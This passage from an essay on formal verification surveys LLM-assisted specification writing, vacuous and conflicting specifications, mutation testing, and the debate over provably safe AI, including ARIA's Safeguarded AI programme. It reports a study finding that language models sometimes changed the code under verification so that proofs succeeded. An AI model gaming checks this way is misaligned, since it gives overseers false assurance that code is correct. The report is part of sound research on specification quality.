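*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn written requirements into a formal document, which people can compare with the original, and then into checks on C code. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) adds a step that sets aside requirements that cannot be verified with the system model. Both approaches translate requirements that somebody has already written, so neither addresses the missing rule about pedestrians.

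### Checks that need no complete requirement

Engineers can detect some bad specifications without knowing the full requirement. One common fault is vacuity. The rule "brake if a pedestrian is ahead and v > 20" holds for the car above only because its speed never exceeds 15. A solver can search for a reachable state in which the rule's condition is true. If there is none, the rule constrains nothing.

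Vacuous specifications are common when the only test is whether a proof succeeds. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 program specifications that a verifier had accepted. In 25.7 per cent of them, either the specification placed no condition on the result or the language model had changed the code. Many others accepted wrong outputs. Houdini, which starts with a list of candidate statements and deletes those that fail, had the highest rate of successful proofs, up to 94 per cent, but at most 2 per cent of its specifications were adequate by the paper's main measure. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most existing work judges a specification by whether an implementation satisfies it, a test that the invariant v ≥ 10 would pass.

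Mutation testing detects specifications that are too weak. An engineer damages the system on purpose and checks whether some proof now fails. Deleting the guard a = 0 on the bridge was such a mutation, and only the proof of the one-way rule failed. But a mutation can also be an improvement. If someone changes the car's lower speed limit from 10 to 0, the proof of v ≥ 10 fails, which shows only that the invariant constrains the controller. An engineer has to look at the mutated run, see a car stopping for a pedestrian, and realise that the specification forbids it.

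Requirements can also conflict. "Never open the doors while the train is moving" and "open the doors if there is a fire" are both sensible, but a solver can find that no action satisfies both when there is a fire on a moving train. It can't determine which rule should take priority. Some conflicts appear only over time, as with the lane vehicle that starts at 6 and has to stay within 8.

All of these checks end with a person reading something, so it matters how the specification is written. *Vancomycert* uses the specification language Vehicle to state drug-dosing requirements in ordinary clinical quantities, which a doctor can judge, instead of the rescaled numbers that the network takes as input. It would be reasonable to list generated candidates about known hazards first and to show each candidate with a run that it forbids. For example, a run in which a car waits at a crossing would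 show the problem with the harmless-looking rule "The car may never drive slower than 10".

### Can anyone specify safety well enough to prove it?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems around three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that developers of sufficiently capable or risky AI should have to show that it meets safety standards at least as strict as the high ones society already sets for critical infrastructure. Testing may not be enough to show this, because an attacker may find an input the testers missed, whereas a proof covers every input in the model.

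Sanjit Seshia and colleagues point out in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* that perception tasks can be hard or impossible to specify formally. For example, nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. One way round this is to specify the whole system, for instance by requiring that the car hit nobody, and not write a separate specification for the camera network.

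In practice, much research has proved easier properties. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), verification of learned models has concentrated on local robustness, the property that a small change to an input doesn't change the output. This property doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, but a network that misses a pedestrian both before and after the change also satisfies it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes networks for choosing video bitrates, with specifications that limit prediction errors or require the output to change in one direction as an input grows. The organisers tailored these to the competition. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties that people can express for neural networks as a current challenge.

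Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model and a specification move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He doesn't object to formal verification as one method among several, but he would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. His best example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so no one could write that specification today, however good the provers became. He also argues that even a fairly small language model is far too large for formal verification tools.

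One reply to the point about size is to prove something about a program extracted from the network, rather than about the network itself. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a tool that extracted a Python program from a trained network. He and his colleagues then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and it avoids the harder problem of finding the requirement, since everyone agrees on what addition is. Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. But the bounds for drugs come largely from clinical trials, so the comparison supports demanding evidence more than demanding proof.

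The largest practical test was to be *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally set out to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the programme no longer needed to fund specialised ones. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, although existing projects continue. Critics can't count the change as a failure of specification, because the reason was the speed of AI progress. But the programme will now produce less evidence on the question that divides the two sides.

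They now largely agree on where the difficulty lies. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as AI takes over proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to understand and audit them. She wants tools that help people state goals they have never put into words and that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also treats a specification as a choice about acceptable risk, and asks how the people it affects should take part in making that choice.

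The strongest argument for her side is that a specification can be useful without covering every harm. The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues needed only positions, speeds and braking limits, not a definition of good driving. There is no such short list of measurable quantities for requiring that a DNA sequence be safe for humans. For cases in between, finding the requirements may be slow and consist mostly of talking to people. One of the programme's teams, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals in the field as well as building its mathematical models.
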